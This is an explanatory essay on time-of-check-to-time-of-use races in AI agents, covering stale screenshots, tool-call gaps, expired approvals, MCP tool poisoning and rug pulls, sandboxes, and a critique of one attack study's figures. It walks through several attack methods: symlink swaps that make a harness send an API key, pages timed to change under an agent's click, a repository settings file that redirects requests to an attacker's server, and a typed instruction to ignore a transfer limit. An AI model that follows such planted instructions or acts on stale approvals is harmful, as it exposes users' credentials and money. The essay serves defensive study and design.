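1. The program asks the operating system whether the user may read `report.txt`. The user owns the file, so the answer is yes.
2. The user replaces `report.txt` with a symbolic link, a small file that points to another path. This one points to a file of password data that only administrators may read.
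3. The program opens `report.txt`. The operating system follows the link, and the user receives the password data.

The program checked a name, and a name can refer to different files at different times. A safer program opens the file first and then checks the open file, because its reference stays attached to that file even if someone reuses the name. Some system calls combine the check and the use, which leaves no time for a change between the two.

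An agent's harness can have the same bug. Suppose the harness lets the agent read only files in the project folder, and a script from the stranger's contribution is running in the sandbox. The harness checks that `notes.txt` is in the folder. The script then replaces the file with a link to the API key in the home directory. The harness runs outside the sandbox with the developer's permissions, so it follows the link and sends the key to the model.

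For ordinary programs, the window between checking something and using it is usually very short. In *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU*, Naeem and Henry (2026) studied CVE-2021-30465, a flaw in the container runtime runc. Runc checked a folder by name and then used the name again, which left an attacker a median of at most 28 microseconds (millionths of a second) to swap the folder. The flaw's discoverer demonstrated it by racing 19 containers against four programs that kept swapping the folder. Six containers escaped, whereas a smaller setup had always failed.

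Naeem and Henry's tool, Chronos, pauses runc between the check and the use so that the swap always arrives in time. The attack worked in all 100 runs with the pause and in 603 of 2,000 without it. During testing, a swap that comes too late makes a vulnerable program look safe. Two simpler tests that checked only the outcome made this mistake in 800 trials.

### When does a change matter?

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a formal condition for these bugs in agents that use a web browser. Let *s*_c be the state of the page at the time of the check, *s*_u its state at the time of use, and *a* the action the agent has chosen. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the concrete element or value that the action refers to in state *s*. A TOCTOU bug occurs when

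*s*_c ≠ *s*_u and Bind(*a*, *s*_c) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*_u).

In the file example, the action is "open `report.txt`". The file name refers to the user's report during the check, but to the password data by the time the file is opened. On a web page, the action might be "click at this point on the screen", which applies to whatever button is there at the time.

The second half of the condition implies the first, because the same action in the same state always has the same target. Stating both is still useful because a page can change without changing the target. If a news site adds a headline at the bottom while the agent is about to click a link at the top, only the first half is true and the change does no harm.

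The condition covers changed values as well as moved buttons. Expired login codes fit it less well, since the agent submits the same code in the same box and the only change is that the server no longer accepts it. Jiang and colleagues still include expired codes, which do cause the same kind of failure.

### From microseconds to seconds

A conventional program checks information and uses it within a few instructions. An agent takes a snapshot of the page or screen, then waits for the model to choose an action. That wait makes up most of the time in which the page or screen can change before the agent acts.

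Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average of 6.51 seconds between snapshot and action over ten desktop tasks, and a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, report 4.18 to 15.43 seconds for six Android agents. Xu's average is about 230,000 times as long as runc's window. Faster models will shorten the window, but a model that answered in half a second would still leave one about 18,000 times as long as runc's.

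The agent also can't see what happens during those seconds. A person watches the screen while moving the mouse and will usually notice if an advert slides under the pointer. The model works from a fixed snapshot, and reasoning about it, however careful, can't reveal a later change. Qian and colleagues found that safety measures that force the agent to wait or think for longer can even make the problem worse.

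Acting on outdated information can turn a phone agent into a confused deputy. Qian and colleagues showed that an app with no sensitive permissions could redirect an agent's taps to a different app. Android isolates apps from one another, but the agent can act across all of them, so the redirected tap could do things the hostile app had no permission to do.

### Changes between tool calls

Research on these bugs in agents is recent. Rashidi's July 2026 survey of 39 papers includes only two in this category, though more work has appeared since.

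An agent often reads something with one tool call and acts on it with another, and the information can change between the two. To study this problem, Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, adapted the 97 tasks in AgentDojo into a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench. They removed the prompt injection tasks and the tasks with only one tool call, which left 66. They then went through each task's reference sequence of tool calls by hand and labelled 56 of the 66 tasks vulnerable, meaning that a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could change in between.

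The label means that a harmful change is possible. Nobody attacked the agent, and many of the possible changes are unlikely or minor. The figure mostly reflects the fact that office work consists of reading things and then acting on them.

Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences on an agent running GPT-4o:

- *Prompt rewriting* changes the user's request before the agent sees it. "Check if file X exists. If it does, open it" becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at the time of access. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 and made no safe plan vulnerable.
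- *State integrity monitoring* tries to detect risky sequences. GPT-4o reads the descriptions of all the tools and labels each pair in which the first could check something that the second relies on. The monitor then watches for those pairs as the agent works. It caught 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent itself produced.
- *Tool fusing* replaces a risky pair with one tool that performs both steps. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average time between the two steps from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

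Lilienthal and Hong suggest that rewriting the requests did little because the originals were so explicit. Another likely reason is that the agent still had separate tools for reading and acting, so it couldn't do both at once even when asked to.

The monitor missed most vulnerable sequences because it had access only to the tool descriptions. Reading a calendar and then sending an email may be risky or harmless, depending on what the user asked for. The monitor scored 0.57 on the agent's own sequences on a standard measure of how well a detector separates risky cases from safe ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

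Tool fusing looks much more effective, but judging from the published logs, the 0.07 seconds seems to overstate the benefit. In one task, the agent has to post employees' hobbies on the company's website. It reads a page on Eve's blog, and the model writes the post. The monitor only then swaps the posting tool for a fused tool that fetches a page and posts.

By that point, the text of the post is already fixed. If Eve had edited her page while the model was writing, the fused tool would have had to compare the new copy with the old one to prevent the error, and the logs contain no such comparison. The fused tool's two steps run close together, but the post still relies on the older, first reading. In another logged task, the agent picks a Slack channel because of a message in it, and the fused tool re-reads only the list of channels, not the message.

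Fusing tools works better if the combined tool makes the decision itself. For example, a tool that buys a ticket only if it costs no more than $600 can look up the price and buy in one operation, without waiting for the model in between.

Lilienthal and Hong report that the share of executed task runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8% when all three defences were used together. The 12% seems inconsistent with their other results, in which 55 of 66 plans (83%) were vulnerable. It may count only the runs that the monitor flagged, because the monitor caught 14% of the vulnerable plans, or about eight, and eight out of 66 is 12%.

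The paper doesn't give this explanation, which is only a guess that fits the numbers. If it is right, flagged runs fell from about eight to about five, as counted by a monitor that misses most vulnerable sequences. The drop from 12% to 8% would then be very weak evidence that the combination made the agent safer.

### Changes between looking and clicking

Jiang and colleagues studied the shorter gap within a single step, between when the agent looks at a page and when it clicks. They tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases, which they call DynWeb. Nine cases use pages they built to change on a fixed schedule, and five use real websites.

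| What changes | Cases on built pages | Cases on real sites |
|---|---|---|
| The layout | A pop-up covers a link, a row of adverts rotates, a late advert pushes an item away | Rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon |
| The data | A ticket price rises, a share price drops, an item sells out, an auction bid passes the limit | Apple's share price, the price of Bitcoin, a shared Google spreadsheet |
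| Whether a step is still valid | A one-time password expires, a CAPTCHA (a test to show that the user is human) times out | None |

Seven of the ten agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, avoided the error in all five layout cases but failed in the remaining nine.

Those three agents did better because they choose a page element instead of a point on the screen. If an agent clicks at coordinates, the browser sends the click to whatever is there, even if an advert has just taken the button's place. If the agent names the button, the browser can find it in its new position. If the button has gone, the action usually fails, which is safer than clicking something else.

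How an agent acts on a page matters more than how it reads the page. Midscene, another of the ten, reads the page's underlying structure but clicks by coordinates, and it failed every layout case.

Choosing the right element doesn't protect an agent from changes in the data. For example, a user asks the agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs at most $600. The agent sees a price of $500, but the price rises to $700 while the model is deciding. The "Buy" button is still the right button, but clicking it now breaks the user's instruction. A password that expires before the agent submits it causes a similar problem. The server will refuse it even if the agent enters it in the right box, and an agent that keeps retrying at the same speed may never log in.

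Jiang and colleagues timed the changes on the built pages to fall within the window, so these results show that the agents don't notice such changes, but not how often the changes occur in practice. Some cases are also harsher than everyday use. For example, the built ticket page never shows the new price at checkout, whereas a shop that shows the total before payment gives the agent another chance to stop. The share price and Bitcoin cases are weak evidence of a security problem, because those prices update every few seconds and a price read aloud by a person could also be slightly out of date.

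### Checking again just before the action

Jiang and colleagues propose a last check before each action, which they call pre-execution validation. It works like this:

1. When the agent takes its snapshot, the software attaches two monitors to the page. One records added or removed elements and changes to text, links and other important properties. The other records changes in the size of visible elements.
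2. The monitors keep recording while the model chooses an action.
3. Just before the action, the software looks at the records.
4. If they are empty, the action goes ahead. If they contain any change, the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

They added this check to OpenAI's sample computer-use agent, one of the seven agents that had failed every test, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Without the check, the error occurred at least once in every case. It never occurred with the check, which added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

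A warning in the system prompt to be careful about page updates made no difference, which is unsurprising because a warning doesn't give the model a newer snapshot.

About 0.13 seconds remain between the check and the action. Software outside the browser can't freeze a page, and current browsers give it no general way to check something and click in one indivisible step. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could let an agent submit a click together with a condition that must still be true.

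Code inside the browser is better placed to check whether information has changed before an agent acts on it. Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, includes a check for browser agents that runs immediately before a tool acts. According to comments in the code, nothing else in the browser can change between the check and the action. If the check fails, Chromium logs the failure and ends the request.

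Chromium's check is narrower than the one Jiang and colleagues tested. When an agent clicks at screen coordinates, Chromium's browser-side code compares the frame under the click with the frame the agent last saw there. A frame is a section of the page with its own document, such as an embedded advert. The check may catch an advert that has moved under the click, but it doesn't compare prices.

Xu tested a similar last check for desktop agents, which takes a fresh screenshot and compares it with the old one. It stopped all 180 attacks that visibly changed the screen and raised no false alarms in 30 normal trials. But it missed almost all of the 45 attacks that changed a web page invisibly, so a check needs to examine the page's structure as well as its appearance. Xu assumes the attacker's program is already running on the user's desktop, where it could often do harm without involving the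 agent.

### How likely is a change within the window?

For a page that nobody is manipulating, a simple estimate shows why a shorter window helps. Suppose the page changes at random moments, once a minute on average. The chance of no change during a window of *w* seconds is e^(−*w*/60), so the chance of at least one change is

1 − e^(−*w*/60).

For a window of 10 seconds, this is about 15%. For the 0.13 seconds that remain after a last check, it is about 0.2%. Because an agent takes many actions, even a small chance at each step can add up over a task:

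| Window | Chance of a change for one action | Chance of at least one over 40 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 28 microseconds | 0.00005% | 0.002% |
| 0.13 seconds | 0.2% | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 15% | 99.9% |

These figures count every change, but most changes on a real page don't affect what the agent is about to do, so the rate of actual errors would be lower.

The estimate also assumes that the timing of the changes is unrelated to the agent, which is false if an attacker controls the page. The page can start a timer when it loads and change a few seconds later, while the model is still deciding. With a ten-second window, the attacker can succeed nearly every time, although the formula gives only 15%.

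Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, show how much timing matters in a test with a database. Their agents' tools updated records such as jobs, files and user permissions. One design read the record, checked that the update was still safe, and then wrote the update as a separate step. When changes arrived at random, at most 0.2% of its writes were unsafe. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change into the gap between check and write, 45.5% were unsafe. That was every harmful change in the test, so the check gave no protection at all. (A database can avoid this gap by doing the check and the write as one operation.)

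A last check makes the attack harder, because the attacker must hit a window of 0.13 seconds without knowing exactly when the model will finish planning. Jiang and colleagues calculate the odds for a model whose planning time is equally likely to take any value between *a* and *b* seconds. If the window's length, *w*, is shorter than *b* − *a*, the attacker's best chance of hitting it is *w*/(*b* − *a*). With planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, that is 0.13/5, or 2.6%.

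In practice, the attacks succeeded less often than the simple model predicts. Jiang and colleagues made 1,000 attempts with a change at a fixed time, of which two succeeded, and 1,000 with a change at a random time, of which three succeeded. They point out that real planning times don't follow the model.

At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker who can make 100 attempts has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. But many of the failed attempts would cancel the agent's action and alert the user, so an attentive user would probably notice long before the hundredth.

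A cleverer attacker may not have to guess when to change the page, because a web page can run code that makes the change when someone clicks a button. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a payment form that replaces the recipient at the moment of submission, and proposes comparing the approved recipient with the one in the data that leaves the browser. The 0.13 seconds is therefore a good guide to the risk from accidental changes and badly timed attacks, but not to the risk from a page that reacts to the click.

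### What happens after an action stops

Jiang and colleagues counted wrong actions, not completed tasks. Stopping is correct if a ticket has become too expensive. In other cases, stopping is safe but leaves the task undone, such as when an article remains unread or a user remains logged out.

If a page updates every five seconds and the model needs ten seconds to choose an action, a check that stops the agent whenever a change looks relevant will never let it act. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates, such as refreshed adverts, can cause unnecessary stops, but they didn't measure how often.

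Zheng and colleagues measured the same problem in their database. When a record had changed in a harmless way, a check for any change at all blocked the action 80% of the time, while a check of only the facts the action depended on never blocked it. For the plane ticket, the second check would read the price again and ignore the adverts. However, someone has to work out which facts matter, and the check can't catch a change in a fact that nobody listed.

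The agent's next step also depends on the feedback it gets from the harness. Zheng and colleagues blocked unsafe updates by four small open models. The models retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the record had changed and given a possibly outdated copy, but just 1.6% of the time when they were told which condition had failed and its current value. Larger models may need less help, but a clear explanation adds little overhead.

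Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, found a similar effect with stronger models and no attacker. In one test, Claude Opus 5 had to book a clinic appointment, and the booking site changed the session's location after the agent had seen it. They ran 16 versions of the task under three conditions:

| What the agent saw before confirming | Successful bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
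| A reminder to check the location, with a link | 2 of 16 |
| The same reminder and link, with the new location | 15 of 16 |

The reminder appeared at the right moment and linked to the answer, yet it helped in only two cases. The warning in Jiang and colleagues' test also failed. Together, these results are a good reason not to rely on telling an agent to be careful.

Instructions may work better when they say exactly what has to be current. Kadu and colleagues also had agents approve insurance claims while the payment limit changed. The instructions for this task referred to the policy in force at approval, and Opus 5 looked up the limit again on its own and succeeded in all ten cases. The two tasks differed in other ways too, so the wording may not be the whole explanation. The wording also wasn't enough for every model. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in one case out of ten when the screen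 didn't show the new limit and in nine when it did. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to five. These samples are small, and the result for Sonnet 5 is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study.

A harness can fetch the important values again and show them to the agent before the agent commits to an action. The values could still change while the model responds, so the harness also needs to compare the current values with the ones it showed the agent when it carries out the action. If they differ, it can send the agent the new values and let it decide again.

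## Which approvals go out of date, and does a sandbox help?

An approval is also a check that later actions rely on. The user judges a project, tool or request as it is at that moment, but the harness may keep applying that decision for weeks. The check-use window for a standing approval lasts until somebody withdraws the approval, compared with seconds for a click.

### Trusting a project

When a developer opens an unfamiliar repository, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. The repository can contain settings that the harness follows and code that it runs, so the harness has to wait for the answer before acting on either. Anthropic has fixed two flaws in Claude Code that let it act before the developer answered.

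The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has a record for each. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), a bug in the trust dialog of versions before 1.0.111 let a project run its own code before the user had accepted. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* explains how the API key leak mentioned earlier worked:

1. An attacker puts a settings file in a repository. The file changes `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the address to which Claude Code sends its requests for the model, to a server that the attacker controls.
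2. The user opens the repository.
3. Claude Code reads the file and immediately sends requests to that server, which can reveal the user's key.
4. Claude Code shows the trust prompt. The user can refuse, but the attacker may already have the key.

GitHub rated the first flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10 and the second's at 5.3. The first flaw's higher score is reasonable because code running under the user's account can access far more than one key.

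Rashidi compares the first flaw to a TOCTOU bug, since the action could happen before the check. Strictly speaking, neither flaw required anything to change after the check, because the harness acted before checking. The remedy is to finish the check before acting.

The right order still leaves a true TOCTOU problem. Suppose the developer trusts a harmless repository on Monday, and the harness records the folder's path. On Tuesday the developer downloads the latest changes, which include a stranger's new settings file. A harness that checks only the path will accept the new file because of Monday's approval.

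Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands would not have stopped the key from leaking, because the harness itself sent the requests. A sandbox around the whole agent could have blocked requests to the attacker's address if its network limits were in force before Claude Code started.

### Tools that change after approval

In *tool poisoning*, a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model, for example to read a credentials file before doing anything else. The instructions may be there from the start, or the supplier may add them once people trust the tool, which security researchers call a *rug pull*. An attacker who takes over an honest supplier's account can also add them.

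In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,899 open-source MCP servers. They report rates of 7.2% for conventional vulnerabilities and 5.5% for tool poisoning, but both percentages come from much smaller groups. They dropped projects with fewer than ten GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, which left 583. An ordinary code scanner found vulnerabilities in 42 of those, and half of the 42 exposed credentials such as API keys.

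The researchers tried a specialised scanner for tool poisoning on a random sample of servers, and it worked on 73 of them. The 5.5% figure therefore represents four servers, which they describe as potential cases. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be from about 2% to 13%.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found no tool poisoning in the official MCP registry. The study covered the 21,643 servers listed in August 2026 and searched the source code of 14,353 of them for openly hostile descriptions. The search recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of 13,051 repositories, which weakens the result. But a rate of 5.5% would have produced more than 200 cases among those 4,238, so chance can't explain the difference between 5.5% and zero.

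The two scanners probably count different things, and the servers were collected from different places at different times. Crudely poisoned descriptions seem to be rare in the official registry, but neither study gives a good estimate of how common disguised malicious instructions are.

Changes are much more common. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had what Kraishan calls a silent change, in which the server's description or destination changed but its identifiers stayed the same. Most of these changes were rewritten descriptions, and many may have been harmless edits such as typo corrections.

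More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) had kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan expects that most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Of the servers that changed in any way, at least half did so within a day of first publication.

The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so it can't show how often suppliers change the text the model reads. An agent's harness is better placed to detect these changes, because it receives the current definitions each time it requests a server's list of tools.

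### Permissions that outlast their purpose

A permission can also go out of date because the agent no longer needs it, even if the file or tool hasn't changed. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pass a new timeout setting from `src/api.py` to `src/serialization.py`. The agent needs access to the second file for only part of the task. If it keeps that permission afterwards, an attacker can exploit it through a planted instruction that the agent reads later.

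Santos-Grueiro's system, PORTICO, ends such permissions automatically:

1. Before the task, someone writes a contract. It lists the files the agent may use from the start, the extra files it may request, and the events that end each extra permission.
2. The agent asks for the serialization file. PORTICO consults the contract and creates *handles*, tokens that each allow one kind of access to one file for a limited period.
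3. The agent reads and edits the file through its handles.
4. The tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handles and stops showing them to the model.
5. If the agent tries an old handle, PORTICO refuses. The model may remember the file's name, but the name alone gives it no access.

The model can't extend a permission by claiming that it is still busy. Only trusted events count, such as a test run that PORTICO started or a decision by an authenticated user.

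Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions but never withdrew them. In ten runs, the agent tried to reread a file after its permission should have ended. PORTICO refused every time, and the other version allowed it every time. The results were the same for six scripted attempts to write through an old handle. These tests confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't show how often an agent would misuse an old permission, since the experiment arranged each attempt.

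The added control left more work unfinished. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed list of permitted tools and files. In a supplementary test on real projects, it succeeded in 31 of 42 cases, while the version that didn't withdraw permissions succeeded in all 42. Some permissions ended too early, and some agents didn't ask for new ones. Someone also has to write each contract, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long that takes.

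A simpler option is to limit a permission by time or number of uses. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that supports both, including single-use permissions. These suit payments because approval for one transfer can't authorise a second. A time limit is easy to add but cruder, since a subtask may finish long before the permission expires.

### Tying an approval to its object

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string that a program computes from a file or text. Changing a single character of the input changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. When a user approves a tool, the harness can store a hash of exactly what the user approved, including the tool's description, its schema and the package that contains its code. Before each call, the harness computes the hash again. If the hash has changed, the harness asks the user to approve the tool again.

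Kraishan recommends a version of this in which the client stores a server's host and package hash on first use and notifies the user if either changes. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), a survey of threats to the protocol, also recommends checking such fingerprints when installing a server, combined with reproducible builds, which let others confirm that a package comes from its published source code.

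Deciding what the hash should cover is the difficult part. If the developer approves the command `pytest`, a hash of the command stays the same even if a stranger rewrites the tests it runs. A hash of the whole project would change with every edit, and the developer would soon approve prompts without reading them. A reasonable compromise is to cover what rarely changes and can do the most harm, such as settings files, hooks and tool definitions. Tuesday's new settings file would then trigger a new approval prompt.

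A hash can't cover a remote server's code, because that code runs on someone else's computer. The operator can change what the tool does without changing its description or address. Approving a remote tool therefore means trusting its operator both now and in the future.

Permissions that can expire need a check at the moment of use. Santos-Grueiro's tests handled one request at a time, but a system that handles several at once might have a call under way when the permission ends. Such a system has to check the handle again immediately before the call takes effect, or finish processing either the call or the withdrawal before starting the other. Otherwise, withdrawing a permission stops only new calls.

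For files and network addresses, the harness can keep the object itself instead of looking up its name twice, as Wang and Zheng do in Sandlock. When a sandboxed program asks to connect to an address, it gives the kernel the memory location where the address is stored. Another part of the program could overwrite that memory after the check, so Sandlock copies the address, checks the copy, and uses it to make the connection itself. Sandlock also looks up the permitted site names once, at the start, so later changes to where those names point can't redirect the program.

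This keeps the connection pointed at the address Sandlock checked, but it doesn't control what the server there does. Similarly, a reference to an open file stays attached to that file, but another program may still change the contents.

### Two agents and one calendar entry

When several people or agents can change the same record, the service storing it can number each version. An agent then submits a *conditional write*, which takes effect only if the version number hasn't changed since the agent read the record.

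Suppose a meeting is scheduled on a calendar for 14:00 in Room 1. Ana's agent proposes moving it to 15:00, and Ben's agent proposes moving it to Room 2, which is free at 14:00.

| Step | Ordinary writes | Conditional writes |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents read the entry | 14:00, Room 1 | 14:00, Room 1, version 7 |
| Ana's agent saves "15:00, Room 1" | The calendar accepts it | The calendar accepts it because the version is still 7, and the entry becomes version 8 |
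| Ben's agent saves "14:00, Room 2" | The calendar accepts it, and Ana's change disappears | The calendar refuses because the version is no longer 7 |
| Afterwards | Ana arrives an hour late | Ben's agent reads version 8, checks whether Room 2 is free at 15:00, and tries again |

The calendar has to compare the numbers and save the entry in one operation, or another change could still arrive in between.

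Comparing version numbers also catches changes that comparing the contents would miss. If Ana moves the meeting to 15:00 and then back to 14:00, the entry looks unchanged, but the guests may already have rearranged their day. But correcting a typo in the entry also changes its version number, so Ben's agent may have to try again unnecessarily.

The number protects only this entry. The booking for Room 2 is a separate record, so somebody else could take the room while Ben's agent is deciding. To prevent that, the service would have to update both records together or refuse double bookings.

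Conditional writes can protect approvals too. Suppose Ben's agent asks for permission to change the room, and Ben answers after lunch. The harness can send the change on the condition that the entry is still the version Ben saw. If Ana has moved the meeting in the meantime, the calendar rejects the change, and the harness can show Ben the new time. This works however long Ben takes to answer.

HTTP, the web's basic protocol, has a standard way to attach such a condition to a request, but it works only if the service supports it.

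### What a private copy prevents

A sandbox helps most with changes to files, and only if it gives the agent its own copy of them. On a user's machine, the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex normally let the agent work in the real project folder, so the user's editor and other programs can change those files while the model is generating its next action. The table therefore assumes a sandbox with a private copy.

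| What can change | Direct execution | Sandbox with a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Local files | Any program with access can change them between two of the agent's steps | Only programs inside the sandbox can change the copy |
| Files shared with colleagues | Changes can collide whenever the agent reads or writes | Changes collide when the agent's work returns to the project |
| Remote services | Prices, inboxes and pages can change at any time | The same |
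| Approvals | An outdated approval can expose anything the user's account can reach | An approval can still go out of date, but the sandbox may limit the damage |

Wang and Zheng's Sandlock can create such a copy for a single command. It captures the command's file changes separately, and the user can then keep, discard or just inspect them.

The race returns when the agent's changes are merged into a project that has changed in the meantime. Suppose an agent adds a page of customer records to a company's website. The page calls a function named `check_access` to block unauthorized visitors. While the agent is working, a colleague changes that function so that it only logs who visited, and moves the blocking to a new function. The two sets of changes affect different files, so Git combines them without reporting a conflict. Each set passed its tests before the merge, yet anyone can now read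 the customer records.

A long task makes this more likely. If colleagues change the project at random, once an hour on average, the chance of at least one change is about 49% during a 40-minute task, but only about 0.3% in the ten seconds between reading a file and editing it. A private copy replaces many short windows with one long one, but all the collisions then happen at a single point, where software can look for them.

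The check at that point can work like the calendar's. The project accepts the agent's changes only if its main version is still the one the agent started from. Otherwise, the harness adds the colleagues' changes to the copy, runs the tests on the combination and tries again. The tests have to cover access by strangers, or they will miss the problem on the new page. Designs that hold changes back for review, such as YoloFS, need a similar check because the project can change during the review.

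When several agents attempt the same task from the same starting point, a simpler rule may be enough. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) mentions BranchFS, a file system that keeps the attempts separate and accepts whichever commits first.

A sandbox can't stop a remote price, inbox or web page from changing after a person approves an action. It can save a copy of the page, but the shop will still charge the current price. A sandbox can also lengthen the delay after approval if a person has to approve the connection separately before the action can run.

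Network limits help with one kind of outdated approval. If an MCP server moves to a new host and the sandbox permits only the old one, the connection fails until somebody approves the new address. But the sandbox's own permissions can also go out of date. A site that was safe when the user added it to the permitted list may later change owners, and an exemption for one build command may remain long after the build has finished.

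### Why a snapshot can't unsend an email

Some sandboxes can return to an earlier state if a task goes wrong. Restoring only the files isn't enough, because a running program may still have data in memory about files that no longer exist. DeltaBox, which Dong and colleagues built, therefore saves files and running programs together.

To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of changes and puts an empty layer on top for new ones. To save a running program, it keeps a frozen clone. To go back, it switches to the older layer and starts a new program from the clone. In tests on coding tasks, going back took 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with about 425 and 644 milliseconds for two sandboxes that restore a whole virtual machine. Saving took about 11 milliseconds, which DeltaBox did while waiting for the model.

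That is fast enough to save after every step, which suits agents that try many possible solutions. DeltaBox protects less completely against damage, because it restores only the task's own project folder and programs. If a command changes a file elsewhere in the virtual machine, DeltaBox does not undo the change.

Boyang Yan's *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) applies the idea of a transaction, which either takes full effect or leaves no trace. Rashidi reports that in the study's own tests, this sandbox intercepted 100% of high-risk commands and every rollback succeeded. That result doesn't cover dangerous commands that the tests didn't classify as high-risk. Dong and colleagues, who built a competing system, object that Yan's sandbox takes seconds to save the files and doesn't save the memory of running programs.

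Neither sandboxing nor direct execution can recall an email once the mail provider has delivered it. Restoring a sandbox snapshot changes only the sender's side. The message is on a computer that the sandbox doesn't control, and the recipient may have read it.

It can even make matters worse. The restored agent is back at a point before it sent the email, so it may send the same message again. Dong and colleagues note that a restored agent can safely repeat some requests, such as downloading a package, but that others need help from outside the sandbox. They list three options:

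- The remote service can support transactions of its own, so that it cancels an unfinished change.
- The harness can hold back the agent's output until the work is final.
- The agent can take a compensating action, such as refunding a payment.

For email, holding the message back is the most useful of these, because a later correction doesn't undo what the recipient has already read. The harness can keep the email in an outbox outside the sandbox until the user accepts the work, then check the recipient and the approval again before sending. The agent can't receive a reply in the meantime, so this doesn't suit a task that depends on one.

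The harness also needs to keep its record of approvals outside the snapshot. Otherwise, restoring an earlier state could bring back a permission the user has since withdrawn or a single-use approval the agent has already used.

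## Do experiments show that one design is more secure than another?

In July 2025, Gasmi and colleagues compared two designs by attacking both in the same way and counting how often the attacks succeeded. They used 3,250 attack scenarios and seven language models. One design was function calling, where the application runs the tools itself, and the other was MCP, where separate server programs run them. MCP puts some distance between the agent and its tools, but neither design is a sandbox, so the study only partly tests whether separation helps.

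### Function calling against MCP

Gasmi and colleagues built finance and healthcare agents with equivalent tools under both designs, and kept the default settings from the official documentation. In one of their examples, a banking agent must not transfer more than $10,000 without an extra identity check. An attacker could target the model by typing an instruction to ignore that limit, or target the software around the model by intercepting the agent's tool call and changing the amount from $500 to $50,000. Adding an unauthorised tool and overloading the service also count as attacks on the software.

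Simple attacks, which use one technique, made up 40% of the scenarios. Another 30% combined techniques, and the remaining 30% were chains that moved through several stages of the agent's work.

Three language models helped write the attacks, and security researchers checked and improved 30% of them. One of those models, DeepSeek-R1, also judged whether each attack had succeeded, without being told which design had produced the response. On 300 cases, its verdicts agreed well with those of human experts (Cohen's kappa was 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

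| Target of the attack | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| The software around the model | 88% | 57% |
| The model | 59% | 68% |
| Overall attack success | 73.5% | 62.59% |

Gasmi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how closely the components are connected. Under function calling, the tool list, the model's requests and the code that runs the tools are all in one place, so an attacker who can alter the traffic to the model can add a tool or change an argument. Under MCP, the attacker also has to compromise the server that runs the tool. But MCP passes more text between components and keeps sessions open longer, which creates more places to plant instructions. They conclude that a standard protocol "redistributes rather than eliminates security risks".

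That conclusion is plausible, since separating two programs doesn't stop hostile text from passing between them. But the experiment doesn't establish the cause, because Gasmi and colleagues didn't vary one feature at a time, for example by giving the function-calling agents the extra text that MCP transmits.

Such details mattered in their own tests. When they ran function calling on Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's AWS, attacks on the model succeeded 55% of the time on Azure and 63% on AWS. Attacks on the software succeeded 92% of the time on Azure and 85% on AWS. Changing the cloud provider moved the success rate for attacks on the model by about eight points, almost as much as changing from function calling to MCP.

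### Problems with the figures

The overall rates are almost exactly the plain averages of the rates for the two targets, so they describe a world in which half of all attacks target the software. If the share is *p* instead, the expected success rates in percent are

function calling: 59 + 29*p*

MCP: 68.3 − 11.3*p*

The two are equal when *p* is about 0.23. If only 10% of attacks target the software, function calling is safer, at 62% against 67%. A low share may well be realistic for an agent that reads web pages and email, because anyone can plant text in them, while few attackers can alter the traffic between an application and its model.

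The paper also gives two sets of success rates for simple attacks. One passage reports 56% against function calling and 60% against MCP. Another, which compares the results with earlier benchmarks, reports 45.3% against function calling and 38.7% against MCP, reversing the ranking. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The overall rate for function calling also doesn't fit the stated mix of attacks. Simple attacks succeeded 56% of the time and combined attacks 70%. For the overall rate to reach 73.5%, chained attacks would have to succeed nearly every time, but the highest rate in the paper for any chain is 96%. Averaging the rates for the two targets, regardless of how many attacks each received, would explain the mismatch.

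The chained attacks have the most serious problem. By the paper's definition, each step runs only if the step before it succeeded, so the probability that a chain of *k* steps succeeds is

P(chain) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1 succeeded) × … × P(step *k* | all earlier steps succeeded).

Each added step multiplies the chance of success by a probability of at most 1, so it can't make success more likely. Yet on Azure's function calling, measured success rose from 35% for one step to 95% for five. A chain whose first step works 35% of the time can't work more often than that, and if all five steps worked 35% of the time, the chain would succeed in about 0.5% of attempts.

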